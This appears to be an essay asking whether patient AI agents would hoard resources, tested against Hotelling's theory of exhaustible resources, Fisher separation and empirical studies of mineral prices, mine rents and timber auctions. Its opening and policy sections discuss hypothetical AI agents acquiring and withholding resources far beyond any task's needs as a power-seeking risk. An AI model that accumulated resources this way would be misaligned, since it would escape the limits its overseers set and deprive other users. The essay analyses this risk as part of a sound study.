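# Would Patient AI Agents Hoard Resources? A Test by the Economics of Exhaustible Resources

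## Patience, hoarding and exhaustible resources

An exhaustible resource is a fixed stock, such as ore or oil in the ground, so each unit used now is unavailable later. In economic theory, when the owner sells such a stock depends on the owner's patience, meaning how they weigh income now against income later. People who work on AI safety worry that advanced AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, might gather resources far beyond what any one task needs. A patient agent, which values the far future almost as much as the present, seems to have a reason to acquire resources early and hold them, but it is less clear whether it would keep them off the market.

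People expect software to be patient largely because it need not age or die. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) give the reasoning in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, which tries to explain why nobody has observed alien civilizations. They argue that it is rational to discount the future heavily in a dangerous environment, because nobody can count on surviving to enjoy it. A civilization that has brought its risks close to zero no longer has that reason to discount. If it also runs as software, it can slow its clock or pause, so that even a very long wait feels like almost no time. Similarly, Joe Carlsmith writes in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that AI agents that care about the long run seem more likely to want to keep power for a very long time, while short-sighted ones would give it up once they had finished with it.

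Designers don't have to build patient agents. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, somebody has to choose how far ahead the agent looks, which is the only important thing the theory leaves open. Carlsmith worries that this choice may happen by default, since training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce agents that look far ahead.

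### Discount rates, interest rates and present value

An agent's discount rate is the yearly rate at which it marks down benefits that arrive later. A patient agent has a low discount rate. The present value of a benefit is its value after this markdown. At a discount rate r, an amount X that arrives in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t. For example, 100 in 30 years is worth about 23 today at a discount rate of 5%, and about 74 at 1%.

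The interest rate is the yearly return that anyone with market access can earn by selling an asset and lending the proceeds. *Moral interlude from the wizard and the prophet* describes the discount rate as "like the antimatter version of an interest rate", which is arithmetically right, since interest converts a present sum into a future one and discounting does the reverse. But an agent's discount rate can differ from the market's interest rate. An agent that discounts at 1% may well be in a market where borrowers pay 5%.

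Computer scientists measure patience per step instead of per year. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, the designer sets a number γ between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Economists call such a number a discount factor. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, calls it the "discount rate", although a high discount rate in the economists' sense means impatience and a high γ means patience. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next reward, and it becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 per step forever has a present value of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Hutter treats the same expression as a time scale, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent.

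Steps need not be fixed intervals of real time, so γ alone does not determine how patient an agent is in years. At γ = 0.99, a reward a year away counts for less than 3% of its face value if the agent takes one step a day, but 99% if it takes one step a year.

### Saving, accumulation and withholding

Worries about patient agents tend to conflate behaviours that affect everyone else differently. Saving means consuming less than one's income to have more later. Accumulation means owning a growing share of wealth. Withholding means keeping a resource from sale even though buyers offer the current market price. Hoarding here means both accumulating and withholding, so a hoarder builds up a stock and keeps it off the market.

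Accumulating wealth and withholding resources can easily occur separately. A pension fund that saves for decades may come to own a great deal, while the companies it owns keep selling their goods. A family that refuses every offer for the coal under its farm is withholding, but its share of the world's wealth may be falling. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, argues that once AI can truly substitute for labour, and unless governments redistribute strongly, nearly everything will end up with those among the wealthy who save most and invest for long-run returns. This accumulation works through investment, so the robots and factories stay in use while fewer people own them.

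The effect of patience also depends on what the agent holds. Ore left in the ground for a year does not change in quantity. Farmland, a machine or a share in a company yields income while its owner keeps it, so an owner can refuse to sell the asset for fifty years and still supply the market with what it produces. If a hotel room is empty tonight, the owner cannot store that night to sell when prices are higher. Exhaustible stocks, assets that yield income and services that perish if unused therefore need separate treatment.

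### When waiting pays

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how biologists, psychologists, economists and AI researchers treat choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and gives a general rule for such decisions. In every such choice, the reward grows if the agent waits, while a discount function shrinks. The value of collecting at a given date is the reward at that date multiplied by the discount function. That value rises as long as the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate, so the agent should wait until the growth rate falls to the discount rate and then collect.

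In their simplest example with a definite answer, a reward grows by the same amount each year, so after t years its growth rate is 1/t. An agent that discounts at 5% a year should collect in year 20, when the growth rate has fallen to 5%, and one that discounts at 1% should wait until year 100. The more patient agent waits five times as long, but only because the reward is growing. If the reward stayed the same, both agents would collect immediately. If the growth rate and the discount rate are both constant, there is no best date to wait for, and the agent either takes the reward immediately or waits forever.

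The civilizations in the paper by Sandberg and colleagues are an extreme case. They would spread out, gather matter and energy, and then go dormant, because the minimum energy needed for a computation is proportional to temperature and the universe is cooling. The computing they could get from each saved joule grows exponentially with time, possibly by a factor of 10^30. They would have no reason to wait beyond about 1.4 trillion years, when the background temperature reaches its minimum and saving energy brings no further gain. This looks like hoarding, but besides patience it depends heavily on the resource becoming more useful with time and on the assumption that no rival can take it in the meantime.

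Tannira and Bettencourt apply the rule to a mine. A unit in the ground neither grows nor perishes, so its owner gains by leaving it there only if its scarcity rent, the price minus the cost of extracting one more unit, rises. If the rent rises faster than the discount rate, owners wait. If it rises more slowly, they sell everything now. The price would move if they all waited or all sold, so the market settles only where owners are indifferent between selling today and selling later. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, this happens when the rent rises at the discount rate. Economists usually state the Hotelling rule with the interest rate instead. The two versions agree if every owner discounts at the interest rate, but the usual one makes it easy to overlook the case of one owner who is much more patient than the market.

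The reinforcement-learning version has the same structure. An agent holds a stock and uses part of it at each step, and whatever it leaves is multiplied by a factor A before the next step. If the reward is the logarithm of the amount used, so that each extra unit adds less than the last, the best policy is to use a fraction 1 − γ of the stock at every step. When A is 1, the stock does not grow, like ore, and a patient agent still runs it down, but more slowly. An agent with γ = 0.9 uses a tenth of what remains at each step and halves the stock in about seven steps, while an agent with γ = 0.99 uses a hundredth and takes about 69.

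Tannira and Bettencourt show that if each extra unit is instead worth as much as the last, the agent should use everything at once when γ times A is below 1 and never use anything when it is above 1. At γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1% per step is enough to make the agent hold on forever, while at γ = 0.9 it takes more than 11%. The mathematics therefore supports the familiar picture of a patient machine that saves endlessly, but only if the stock keeps growing and extra units never lose value to the agent. The model also has no market, so the agent has no buyers to refuse.

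Patience can also make an agent spend sooner. Suppose a safe option yields 0.6 per step, and an untried one yields either 1 per step, with 10% probability, or nothing. One trial reveals which. By Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, an agent with γ = 0.9 should stay with the safe option, while an agent with γ = 0.99 should try the other, because the more patient agent gives more weight to the later steps in which the knowledge would be useful.

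### Where discounting comes from

Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three origins. The first is plain impatience, which economists and psychologists often assume without explaining. The second is hazard, the risk that the agent will die or that the reward will spoil or be destroyed. The third is a change in the standard of value, as when inflation or economic growth makes a fixed sum count for less.

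Not dying may not be enough to make software patient. Freedom from ageing removes only one of several hazards, and it may not be the important one even in animals. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those researchers observe in humans and animals. Most human impatience must have other sources, and whether software would share them is an open question.

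AI agents still face some hazards. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ often stands for the chance that the interaction continues for another step, and an operator can end an interaction at any time. An agent with no impatience that faces a 5% chance each year of shutdown or of losing its holdings should value 100 in 30 years at about 21 today, slightly less than a human investor who discounts at 5% would. Caring about its share of all resources could have a similar effect on an agent. If the total grows by 3% a year, an idle stock becomes a smaller share of it every year.

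Imperfect foresight can produce the same behaviour. In the model of *Myopia and Discounting*, agents are perfectly patient but can estimate future events only by noisy simulation. They sensibly rely on their prior expectations where the simulation is poor, so they act as if they discounted an event t years away by a factor of 1 / (1 + at), where a is a constant. If a is 0.05, an event 30 years away gets 40% of full weight. A better forecaster would presumably have a smaller a, so this kind of impatience might fade as AI systems improve.

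Observers therefore cannot infer an agent's discount rate from its behaviour. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slower growth of the reward and faster discounting lead to the same choice. An agent that holds on to a resource may be patient, or it may be quite impatient but expect the resource's price to rise steeply.

### Two literatures

The economic and AI-safety arguments developed separately. Tannira and Bettencourt write that the fields which study discounting "rarely draw on each other". In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) report that economists have largely studied AI as a tool for production, and they ask what changes when AI agents themselves buy, sell and bargain. AI-safety arguments usually start from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, including resources. Miller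 and Yampolskiy (2019) are among the few to draw on both fields. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, they warn that theorists who use economists' standard method of discounting also assume, perhaps without noticing, that an agent's later self will agree with its plans.

No established literature connects the theory of exhaustible resources to what AI agents would acquire and keep, and the economics and AI safety literatures assume rather different agents. The mine owner in the economic theory has secure title to the mine, can sell the ore at a market price and can lend out the proceeds. An agent in the safety literature may have none of these advantages, and may not need them if it can take what it wants.

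## A mine owner with a low discount rate

A single mine is the simplest case in which patience might lead to withholding. *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931), by the American statistician and economist Harold Hotelling, gives the standard theory of when a mine's owner should sell what is in it. In that theory, the interest rate determines how fast the mine is extracted, and any one owner's patience makes no difference as long as they can lend money.

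### Hotelling and the conservation movement

Hotelling opened the article with the American conservation movement, whose supporters felt that minerals and forests were too cheap and that their owners were using them up too fast, leaving too little for later generations. Historians have often read the article as a reply to the movement. If owners compete and everyone discounts at the interest rate, the owners extract at the pace that maximizes the resource's total value to society, so a low price today does not by itself indicate waste.

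Hotelling's reply to the conservationists may have been an afterthought. *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources* (Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha, 2022) shows from his papers that drafts of the introduction from as late as December 1929 do not mention conservation. Hotelling had come to the subject in 1924 while working out how to value a machine that wears out, and he treated a mine as one more asset whose value depends on how its owner works it. This probably helps explain why his theory has the owner compare ore with everything else they could hold.

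Before Hotelling, Gray (1914) asked in *Rent under the Assumption of Exhaustibility* how the prospect of exhaustion and the interest rate affect how intensively an owner works a mine. Gray counted the royalty from a mine as part of its economic rent and considered a single owner who takes prices as given. Hotelling, who did not cite Gray, asked what prices result when all owners take exhaustion and interest into account.

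### Why the rent rises at the interest rate

Hotelling's basic model assumes a known stock, split among many owners who are each too small to affect the price. They have secure title, foresee later prices correctly, and can all lend and borrow as much as they like at one interest rate. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (Ekeland, Schlenker and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption of a known stock and lets exploration turn up new deposits at random. In this model the price still rises at the interest rate on average, but the observed price can jump up or down as exploration goes on.

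*The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2014) illustrates the choice between selling and waiting with a numerical example. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $100 today, the interest rate is 5% and owners expect a price of $110 next year. Selling now and lending the money would bring in only $105, so they leave the oil in the ground. Today's price then rises to about $105, where nobody can gain by switching between oil and loans. Economists call this a no-arbitrage argument.

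If each unit costs c to extract, the same argument applies to the scarcity rent, p − c, instead of the price. If i is the interest rate and p(t) the price after t years, then

p(t) − c = (p(0) − c) × (1 + i)^t.

This equation gives the growth of the rent but not its starting level, which, as Tannira and Bettencourt note, the size of the stock determines. If the price starts too low, the ore runs out while some buyers would still pay more for it, and if it starts too high, some ore never sells. At the right starting price, yearly sales fall as the price rises, and the last unit sells just as the price becomes too high for any buyer.

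### One hundred units and two sale dates

In a simple example, mine owners have 100 units of ore that cost nothing to extract, and they can sell them at two dates 30 years apart. The price at each date is 100 minus the number of units sold then. The interest rate is 5%, so money lent at the first date grows 4.32-fold by the second. Everyone also discounts at 5%.

If owners sold 50 units at each date, the price would be 50 both times. But 50 lent for 30 years grows to 216, so every owner would want to sell at the first date. If they sold 90 units first, the price would be 10 then and 90 later. Since 10 lent for 30 years grows only to 43, they would rather hold. If owners sell q units first, the first price is 100 − q. They sell the remaining 100 − q units later, at a price of q. Owners gain nothing by moving sales between dates when the second price is 4.32 times the first, so q = 4.32 × (100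 − q), and q is about 81.

So about 81 units sell first, at a price near 19, and about 19 sell later, at a price near 81. With a stock of 150 units, both prices would be lower, at about 9 and 41, but in the same ratio.

If everyone uses 1% instead, money grows only 1.35-fold in 30 years. About 57 units then sell first, at a price near 43, and 43 units remain for later buyers, who pay about 57. The first price and the stock left for later buyers both more than double, which may be roughly what people have in mind when they expect patience to keep resources off the market. But this comparison makes everyone more patient and also lowers the interest rate from 5% to 1%, which one patient owner among many does not do.

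### Extraction costs and worsening ore

Extraction costs slow the rise in the price. If each unit costs 10 to extract at either date and the interest rate is 5%, owners sell about 75 units first at a price of 25 and the other 25 later at a price of 75. The rent rises from 15 to 65, which is still 5% a year, but the price rises by only about 3.7% a year, so anyone who watched only the price would think the ore was a poor investment. Owners also sell fewer units first than they would without extraction costs, because a cost paid in 30 years has a lower present value than the same cost paid now.

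Miners tend to take the easy ore first, so each unit they extract makes the remaining ones more expensive to reach. An owner who leaves a unit in the ground therefore gains from any rise in the rent and from lower costs on everything still to be mined. The owner will wait only if these gains together match the interest rate. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, the rent on a unit is 50, and leaving it in place for a year saves 1 in costs. The saving is a return of 2%, so the rent needs to rise by only 3%.

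The worst ore may cost more to extract than any buyer would pay. Patient and impatient owners would both leave it in the ground forever, though an outsider could mistake this for withholding.

### One patient owner in a 5% market

An owner has no reason to prefer one sale date to another when prices follow the Hotelling rule. *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule* (2023) treats this as a serious flaw. The model assumes that the owner wants the most profitable extraction schedule, but it derives a price path on which every schedule is equally profitable, so the owner's problem has no definite solution. The note also objects that the model does not describe the buyers.

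The first point is correct, but it matters less than the note suggests once there is a demand curve. If owners in the example sold only 70 units at first, the price would be 30. An owner who sold at that price and lent the money for 30 years would have 130, while one who held the unit would get only 70, so more owners would sell. Demand therefore determines how many units owners sell at each date, but not which owners sell them, and in principle the patient owners could be the ones that hold.

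Suppose that one small owner discounts at 1% while everyone else, and the interest rate, stays at 5%. This owner values the 81 that a unit of ore will fetch in 30 years at about 60 today, more than three times the current price of 19. The owner would therefore much rather hold the unit than sell it and spend the money. But selling the unit for 19 and lending the money at 5% would also yield 81 in 30 years, so the owner's patience is a reason to save but doesn't favor ore over a loan.

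The result holds even if the owner wants the ore itself, say for a project that starts in 30 years. The owner can sell the unit now, lend the proceeds and buy a unit back for 81 when the project begins. This works as long as borrowers repay and somebody has ore to sell then.

Because the two choices are worth the same, small considerations such as a storage fee or distrust of borrowers can decide between them. A patient owner who kept the ore out of habit would lose nothing, so withholding is consistent with the model. But a patient owner has no more reason to withhold than an impatient one, who can also keep the ore and borrow against it.

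Irving Fisher, another American economist, had made the general argument a year before Hotelling's article appeared. Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, imagines a landowner who can use a piece of land in one of three ways:

| Use of the land | Yearly income | Present value at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | $450 forever | $9,000 |
| Forest | nothing for two years, then $300, $400 and from the fifth year $500 forever | $8,820 |
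| Mine | $2,000, falling by $200 each year until the mine is empty after ten years | $9,110 |

The mine has the highest present value, so the landowner should choose it whatever income pattern he prefers. If he wants a steady income, he can lend most of the early proceeds and receive $455.50 a year forever, $5.50 more than the farm would pay. If he is content to wait, as he would have to with the forest, he can lend more at the start and eventually receive $516 a year, compared with $500 from the forest. The more patient landowner therefore also digs the mine and empties it in ten years.

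The choice does depend on the interest rate. At 4.5% the farm has the highest present value, and at 4% the forest does.

Economists now call this the Fisher separation theorem. The HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment*, which follows a later reading by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, describes two stages. A firm first chooses whatever has the highest present value at the market rate, then borrows or lends to suit its owner's preferences. The owner's patience doesn't affect the first stage.

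Patience matters a great deal to how much a mine owner saves. *The Theory of Intertemporal Allocation* (1987) considers a Robinson Crusoe who gains access to a capital market. Crusoe invests until the last unit of capital earns the market rate, and separately adjusts his consumption until his willingness to wait, at the margin, matches that rate too. The more patient he is, the more he lends, and over a long period this may lead to accumulation. In the model of Borissov and Pakhnin (2016), in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, owners with different discount rates trade freely, and only the most patient still earn income from capital and resources in the long run.

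### An owner who cannot lend

Fisher assumes that his landowner can lend and borrow any amount without risk, and he admits that this assumption is "a violent one". Someone without access to a loan market might not choose the use with the highest present value. For example, an owner whose only wealth was young trees that could not be mortgaged would have to sell some to avoid starving.

Suppose the patient mine owner cannot lend or buy any other asset, so the proceeds of a sale can only be spent or kept as idle cash. Selling a unit now brings in 19. Selling it in 30 years brings in 81, which this owner values at 60 today. The owner therefore sells nothing at the first date.

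An owner at the other extreme, who discounts at 10% and cannot borrow, values the later 81 at less than 5 and sells everything immediately. In *Heterogeneous discount rates*, Malliaris, Mullady and Stefani (1991) study competing firms whose discount rates differ because they face different risks. They prove more generally that every firm whose discount rate exceeds the price's growth rate produces at full capacity.

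The patient owner withholds the entire stock only if each extra unit of income is worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that the owner lives off the mine and values income by its logarithm. An owner who discounts at 1% then sells more than half the stock first, about 57%, and holds 43%. One who discounts at 5% holds 19%, less than half as much.

In the simpler case, where each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, an owner who cannot borrow should hold ore only while its rent grows faster than both the owner's discount rate and the best return on any other asset the owner is free to hold. If another asset pays 5%, it makes no difference whether the owner discounts at 4% or 1%. If there is no such asset, the choice depends only on the discount rate.

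People who cannot lend can save in other ways besides leaving ore in the ground. Fisher thought that where the law restricts lending, would-be lenders would instead buy wealth with distant returns, such as a young forest. He added that where lending is impracticable, the same motives may lead people to accumulate capital faster or use what they already have more slowly. Leaving a mine unworked is an example of slower use.

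### When other owners cannot offset the withholding

One such owner does not affect the price. In the example with a 5% interest rate, owners with access to lending would keep about 19 units for the second date, and they are indifferent to which owners keep them. If patient owners who cannot lend keep 10 units, the others keep only 9, so sales at the first date are still 81. The prices at both dates stay the same until the patient owners keep more than about 19 units in total.

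Beyond that point the other owners have nothing left to release. Suppose the patient owners hold 40 units. The others sell all 60 of their units at the first date, at a price of 40 instead of 19. Thirty years later the patient owners sell their 40 units at a price of 60, which is a rise of about 1.4% a year. The other owners still prefer to sell at the first date because they can earn 5% elsewhere, and the patient owners still prefer to wait because they discount at 1% and have no other investment.

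| Units held by patient owners who cannot lend | Units that sell first | First price | Price 30 years later | Yearly rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 19 | 81 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 2.9% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 57 | 43 | 57 | 1.0% |

When the patient owners hold more than about 43 units, they sell some at the first date. If they kept everything, the price would rise by less than 1% a year, which is too slow to make holding worthwhile even for them. The first price therefore never goes above about 43, its level when everyone discounts at 1%.

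Markets correct early selling more easily than withholding. If some owners sold too much ore at the first date, anyone with money could buy it cheaply and store it for the second. To correct withholding, somebody would have to borrow ore from the owners who are holding it, sell it at the first date, and replace it at the second, but those owners cannot lend.

The patient owners do badly out of this arrangement. Each of their 40 units sells for 60 at the second date. If everyone had been able to lend, selling a unit at the first date and lending the proceeds would have brought in 81. The owners who sell first do better, receiving 40 per unit instead of 19. Because less ore is sold at the first date and more at the second, early buyers pay a higher price and later buyers a lower one.

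The overall loss is fairly small. If we value the ore at what its users would be willing to pay, discounted at 5%, the total falls by about 5%, even though the first price doubles. The owners are saving in the only way they can, not trying to raise the price as a cartel would.

### Restrictions on what AI agents may own

None of these economists wrote about software, so applying their models to AI agents is an inference. Suppose a government wants to stop AI agents from accumulating financial power, so it bars them from making loans or holding deposits, bonds and shares. It still lets them buy and store commodities, perhaps because some of them run factories that need metal. A patient agent with money to spare would then be in the position of the mine owner who cannot lend. The ban would encourage it to hoard metal, because metal would be its only way to make its savings grow, and it might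 keep buying at a rate of return that no ordinary investor would accept.

Letting the agents hold interest-bearing deposits would remove most of this incentive. An agent that discounts at 1% but can earn 5% on a deposit has as much reason to sell its metal as anyone else. The agent could still become rich by saving, so the government would have to decide whether it was more worried about agents owning a lot or keeping materials from other users. A cap on how much material each agent may hold would limit withholding directly, but it would also restrict factories with good reasons to keep large inventories.

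Whether such hoarding would affect prices depends on how much the agents held and on the interest rate. At a higher rate, other owners keep less for the second date, so the agents can affect prices with smaller holdings. At 5%, the agents could hold up to 19 of the 100 units without changing the price at the first date. At 10%, other owners would keep only about 5 units, so holding more than that would change the price.

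The agents would also need to expect the price to rise. If an agent discounts at 1% a year and can store metal for free, it gains from holding the metal only if the price grows by more than 1% a year. Storage costs raise that threshold. In the price records the Minneapolis Fed examined, some going back to 1650, no mineral's price rose by more than 1% a year on average after inflation.

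## Mineral prices, mine accounts and timber auctions since 1870

A patient agent that can lend money gains from stockpiling minerals only if they return at least as much as a loan. Under the Hotelling rule, minerals in the ground return about the same as a loan, and economists have spent decades testing whether this is true. Some have checked whether prices rose, using old price records, which are easy to find. Others have tried to measure scarcity rent, which the rule describes but mine owners seldom report. Livernois (2009) reviewed both kinds of study in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* and concluded that scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far.

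These studies give a rough idea of what an agent would have earned by holding minerals for decades, but none of them measured how patient the owners were.

### Flat prices and U-shaped curves

Barnett and Morse (1963) made the first systematic study of long-run mineral prices. They followed the prices of several raw materials from 1870 to 1957 to learn whether scarcity would slow economic growth, not to test Hotelling's theory. Livernois reports that mineral prices showed no clear rise after adjusting for inflation, although the rate of extraction increased throughout the period. *Depletable Resources*, an annotated reading list on this research, mentions forestry as the only exception.

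*Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices* (Slade, 1982) offered an explanation of how falling prices could be consistent with the theory. Prices can fall when better technology lowers extraction costs faster than scarcity rent rises. The ore mined for copper in the United States contained about 5% metal in 1900 and about 0.7% by the 1970s. The inflation-adjusted price of copper still fell until about 1940, because large earth-moving machines and a new way of concentrating poor ore made extraction much cheaper. By then the industry had finished switching to the new methods, and worsening ore began to push costs up again. Slade therefore expected mineral prices to follow a U-shape, falling and then rising.

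To test this, Slade fitted straight lines and simple curves to the yearly prices of eleven metals and fuels between 1870 and 1978. The straight lines sloped up for some minerals and down for others. The curves were U-shaped for all eleven, and the bend was statistically significant for all but lead. Copper's fitted curve reached its lowest point around 1936 and aluminium's around 1962. Slade concluded that minerals were becoming scarcer.

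But the data end in 1978, a few years after the Arab oil embargo and the large price increases by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. A curve with only one bend tends to turn upward if the last few prices are high, regardless of later prices. According to *Depletable Resources*, the result did not hold up well in later years, and the fitted curves change a lot with the choice of period.

### Trends interrupted by jumps

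A fitted trend helps a forecaster only if prices tend to return to it after a shock. If shocks never wear off, the price wanders, and an apparent trend may be due to chance in the period studied. Statisticians say that such a series has a unit root. Berck and Roberts (1996), in *Natural resource prices*, found unit roots in most of Slade's series after adding 13 years of data. They also showed that price forecasts depend heavily on whether the forecaster assumes shocks wear off.

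Lee, List and Strazicich (2005), in *Nonrenewable Resource Prices*, reached the opposite conclusion about unit roots from similar data. They let each price trend break at up to two dates between 1870 and 1990, wherever the breaks fitted best, and found evidence against a unit root in all eleven series. In their analysis, prices return to a trend, but only until the next break. Livernois summarizes the results as showing more downward trends than upward ones, with jumps in both directions between them. Zinc's price comes closest to a steady rise, but it had two downward corrections.

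The disagreement probably makes little difference to an agent deciding whether to hold a metal, because knowing that a price returns to its trend is of little use if nobody can tell when the trend will break. Antypas, Koundouri and Kourogenis later fitted a wave-shaped curve to the prices of eleven major resources. It fit most of them better than a U-shape did, which they take as evidence against a long-run rise.

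Prices did rise steeply between 2001 and 2007. Livernois calculates that copper rose about 26% a year after inflation and crude oil about 16%. The Hotelling rule cannot explain such fast growth either, because under the rule the interest rate would have had to be far above any that investors could earn.

The choice of inflation measure also affects the trend in real prices. Standard price indexes overstate inflation, partly because they are slow to count new and better goods. Svedberg and Tilton (2006), whose work Livernois describes, corrected for this and found that the real price of copper rose between 1870 and 2000, though it fell by the usual measure. The correction may change our view of whether copper has become scarcer. It doesn't change how copper compares with a loan as an investment, because it raises the real return on both by the same amount.

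### Technology against worsening ore

*Steady-state growth in a Hotelling model of resource extraction* (Lin and Wagner, 2007) presents a version of Hotelling's model in which prices can stay flat indefinitely. Extraction costs rise with the total amount already mined and fall as technology improves. For example, suppose technology lowers costs by 2% a year and each 1% increase in the total mined raises them by 1%. Costs then stay level if the total grows by 2% a year. The price also stays level if demand grows just fast enough to absorb the extra output.

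Lin and Wagner confirmed that the prices of 13 out of 14 minerals had no significant trend from 1970 to 2004. The exception was gold, whose price had a fixed link to the dollar until 1971. They then estimated the effects of technology, worsening ore and demand for each mineral, and tested whether these effects balanced as flat prices require. They could not reject this balance for nine minerals. Lin and Wagner excluded silver because its estimated demand curve sloped the wrong way, leaving eight minerals for which they considered the model valid.

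This support is weaker than it sounds because imprecise estimates make it easier for a mineral to pass the test. The estimates for oil imply that extraction would have to grow to keep costs level but shrink to keep the price level, yet oil passes. The model also lets the recoverable stock grow forever, which Lin and Wagner admit is impossible on a finite planet. But they do show that flat prices are compatible with owners who look ahead and maximize profit.

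In their flat-price case, the scarcity rent is also constant, so an owner who leaves ore in the ground gains only because doing so keeps later extraction cheaper. Someone who stores refined metal in a warehouse doesn't get this benefit and so earns nothing, even before storage costs.

### Reserves that grow with production

In *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues looked for signs of exhaustion in 48 mineral commodities between 1957 and 2015. Thallium, a minor metal, was the only one whose price had a significant overall trend. They also compared production with reserves, the known deposits currently worth mining. Production rose for most minerals, but reserves grew with it, and the typical mineral had about 50 years of reserves left throughout the period.

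Pretis and colleagues suggest that 50 years may simply be how far ahead the industry plans extraction and exploration. If so, reserves are more like a shop's inventory than a fixed stock, and an agent that bought up known deposits and left them idle would then give other firms a reason to look for more. Exploration does not always keep reserves from falling, though. *Depletable Resources* reports that copper reserves rose from 100 million to 350 million tonnes between 1950 and 1990, while tin reserves fell from 6 million to 4.2 million.

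### Demand and price swings since 1900

*What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?* (Capliez, Grekou and colleagues, 2026) uses annual world production and American prices for up to 65 minerals, with records starting as early as 1900, and takes shipping costs as a measure of world economic activity. Its statistical model divides unexpected price movements into those due to supply, to demand across the whole economy, and to demand for the particular mineral. To tell these apart, the model relies partly on earlier estimates of how strongly buyers and producers respond to prices.

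| Period | Demand for the particular mineral | Economy-wide demand | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1913 | 62% | 17% | 21% |
| 1914–1918 | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| 1948–1970 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 1998–2020 | 57% | 27% | 16% |

Demand explains most of the variation in every period, and the share due to supply has declined. Capliez and colleagues also note that real prices in recent years were mostly below their long-run average. They find little support for the idea that growing scarcity has driven prices.

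The price levels support this conclusion more directly than the percentages do. A scarcity rent that rose slowly and predictably would not count as a shock, so the table would leave it out. The model has no separate category for buying a metal to store it, so stockpiling would probably fall under demand for the particular mineral. The study therefore cannot show that hoarding has had no effect on prices. It also finds that production responds only weakly to prices in the short run, which suggests that a very large stockpiler could raise a metal's price for some years before new mines opened.

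### Scarcity rent in nickel and copper mines

Rent can rise even while the price stays flat. Suppose a unit of metal sells for 100, of which 95 covers extraction and 5 is rent. If the rent grows at 5% a year, it reaches about 22 after 30 years, but the price rises to only 117, or about 0.5% a year. If extraction costs also fall by 0.6% a year, the price hardly changes.

These proportions are realistic for nickel. According to Livernois, Cairns (1981) estimated that scarcity rent made up no more than 5% of the value of Canadian nickel. Canada's known reserves at the time were about 70 times yearly extraction. At an interest rate of 5%, 100 received in 70 years is worth only about 3 today, so the prospect of running out would be expected to add little to the price.

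Stollery (1983) studied the International Nickel Company, which dominated the world nickel market, from 1947 to 1974. The estimated rent was again small, but it grew fairly steadily, much as Hotelling's theory predicts. Cairns replied that the rent had also stayed at a roughly constant share of the price, as it would if a monopolist added a fixed markup to its costs. Ellis and Halvorsen (2002) later separated the resource rent from the monopoly markup and found that most of the gap between price and cost came from market power.

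Farrow (1985) obtained confidential monthly records from a single underground mine for 1975 to 1981. Farrow estimated the cost of extracting one more unit each month, subtracted it from the market price to get the rent, and used the changes in rent to estimate the implied interest rate. That rate was negative in every version of the model. Young (1992) found that data from fourteen Canadian copper mines did not fit the rule, and Halvorsen and Smith (1991) strongly rejected it for Canadian metal mining as a whole. Farrow acknowledged that such a test can fail because the cost estimate is wrong, even if the rule is right.

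Slade and Thille (1997) re-examined the fourteen copper mines, this time allowing for risk. Investors accept a low return on an asset that does well when their other investments do badly, so even a falling rent can in principle fit a version of Hotelling's rule. With this adjustment, they could no longer reject the rule. They warned, however, that their test had little power, so it would often fail to reject the rule even if the rule were false. An agent could still sensibly hold some copper as insurance, but this reason applies to impatient investors too.

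### Old-growth timber

The most favourable evidence comes from a study by Livernois, Thille and Zhang (2006) of public auctions of old-growth timber in the American Pacific Northwest. The trees are several hundred years old, so they are effectively irreplaceable. Logging firms bid for the right to cut a tract, and their bids reflect what the timber is worth after the cost of logging. Winning bids are therefore close to a direct record of scarcity rent, and the researchers didn't have to estimate it from mine accounts.

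They adjusted the rule because standing trees occupy land with other uses. They then estimated the interest rate that the bids implied, much as Farrow had done for the mine, and got a believable 8.6%. In his later review, Livernois calls these results by far the most favourable in the literature, but notes that volatile bids again gave the tests low power.

Timber may fit better because everyone can see how much of it there is in an old forest. A mining company revises its estimate of what is underground as it digs and explores, and the rent changes with each revision.

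### What buyers pay for reserves

Miller and Upton (1985) found a way to test the rule without following prices over time. If scarcity rent rises at the interest rate, a unit has the same present value whenever its owner sells it. A deposit should therefore be worth today's rent multiplied by the number of units in it, which Miller and Upton called the Hotelling valuation principle. For example, if oil sells for 60 a barrel and costs 20 to extract, a field with a million barrels should be worth 40 million, whether the owner plans to empty it in five years or fifty.

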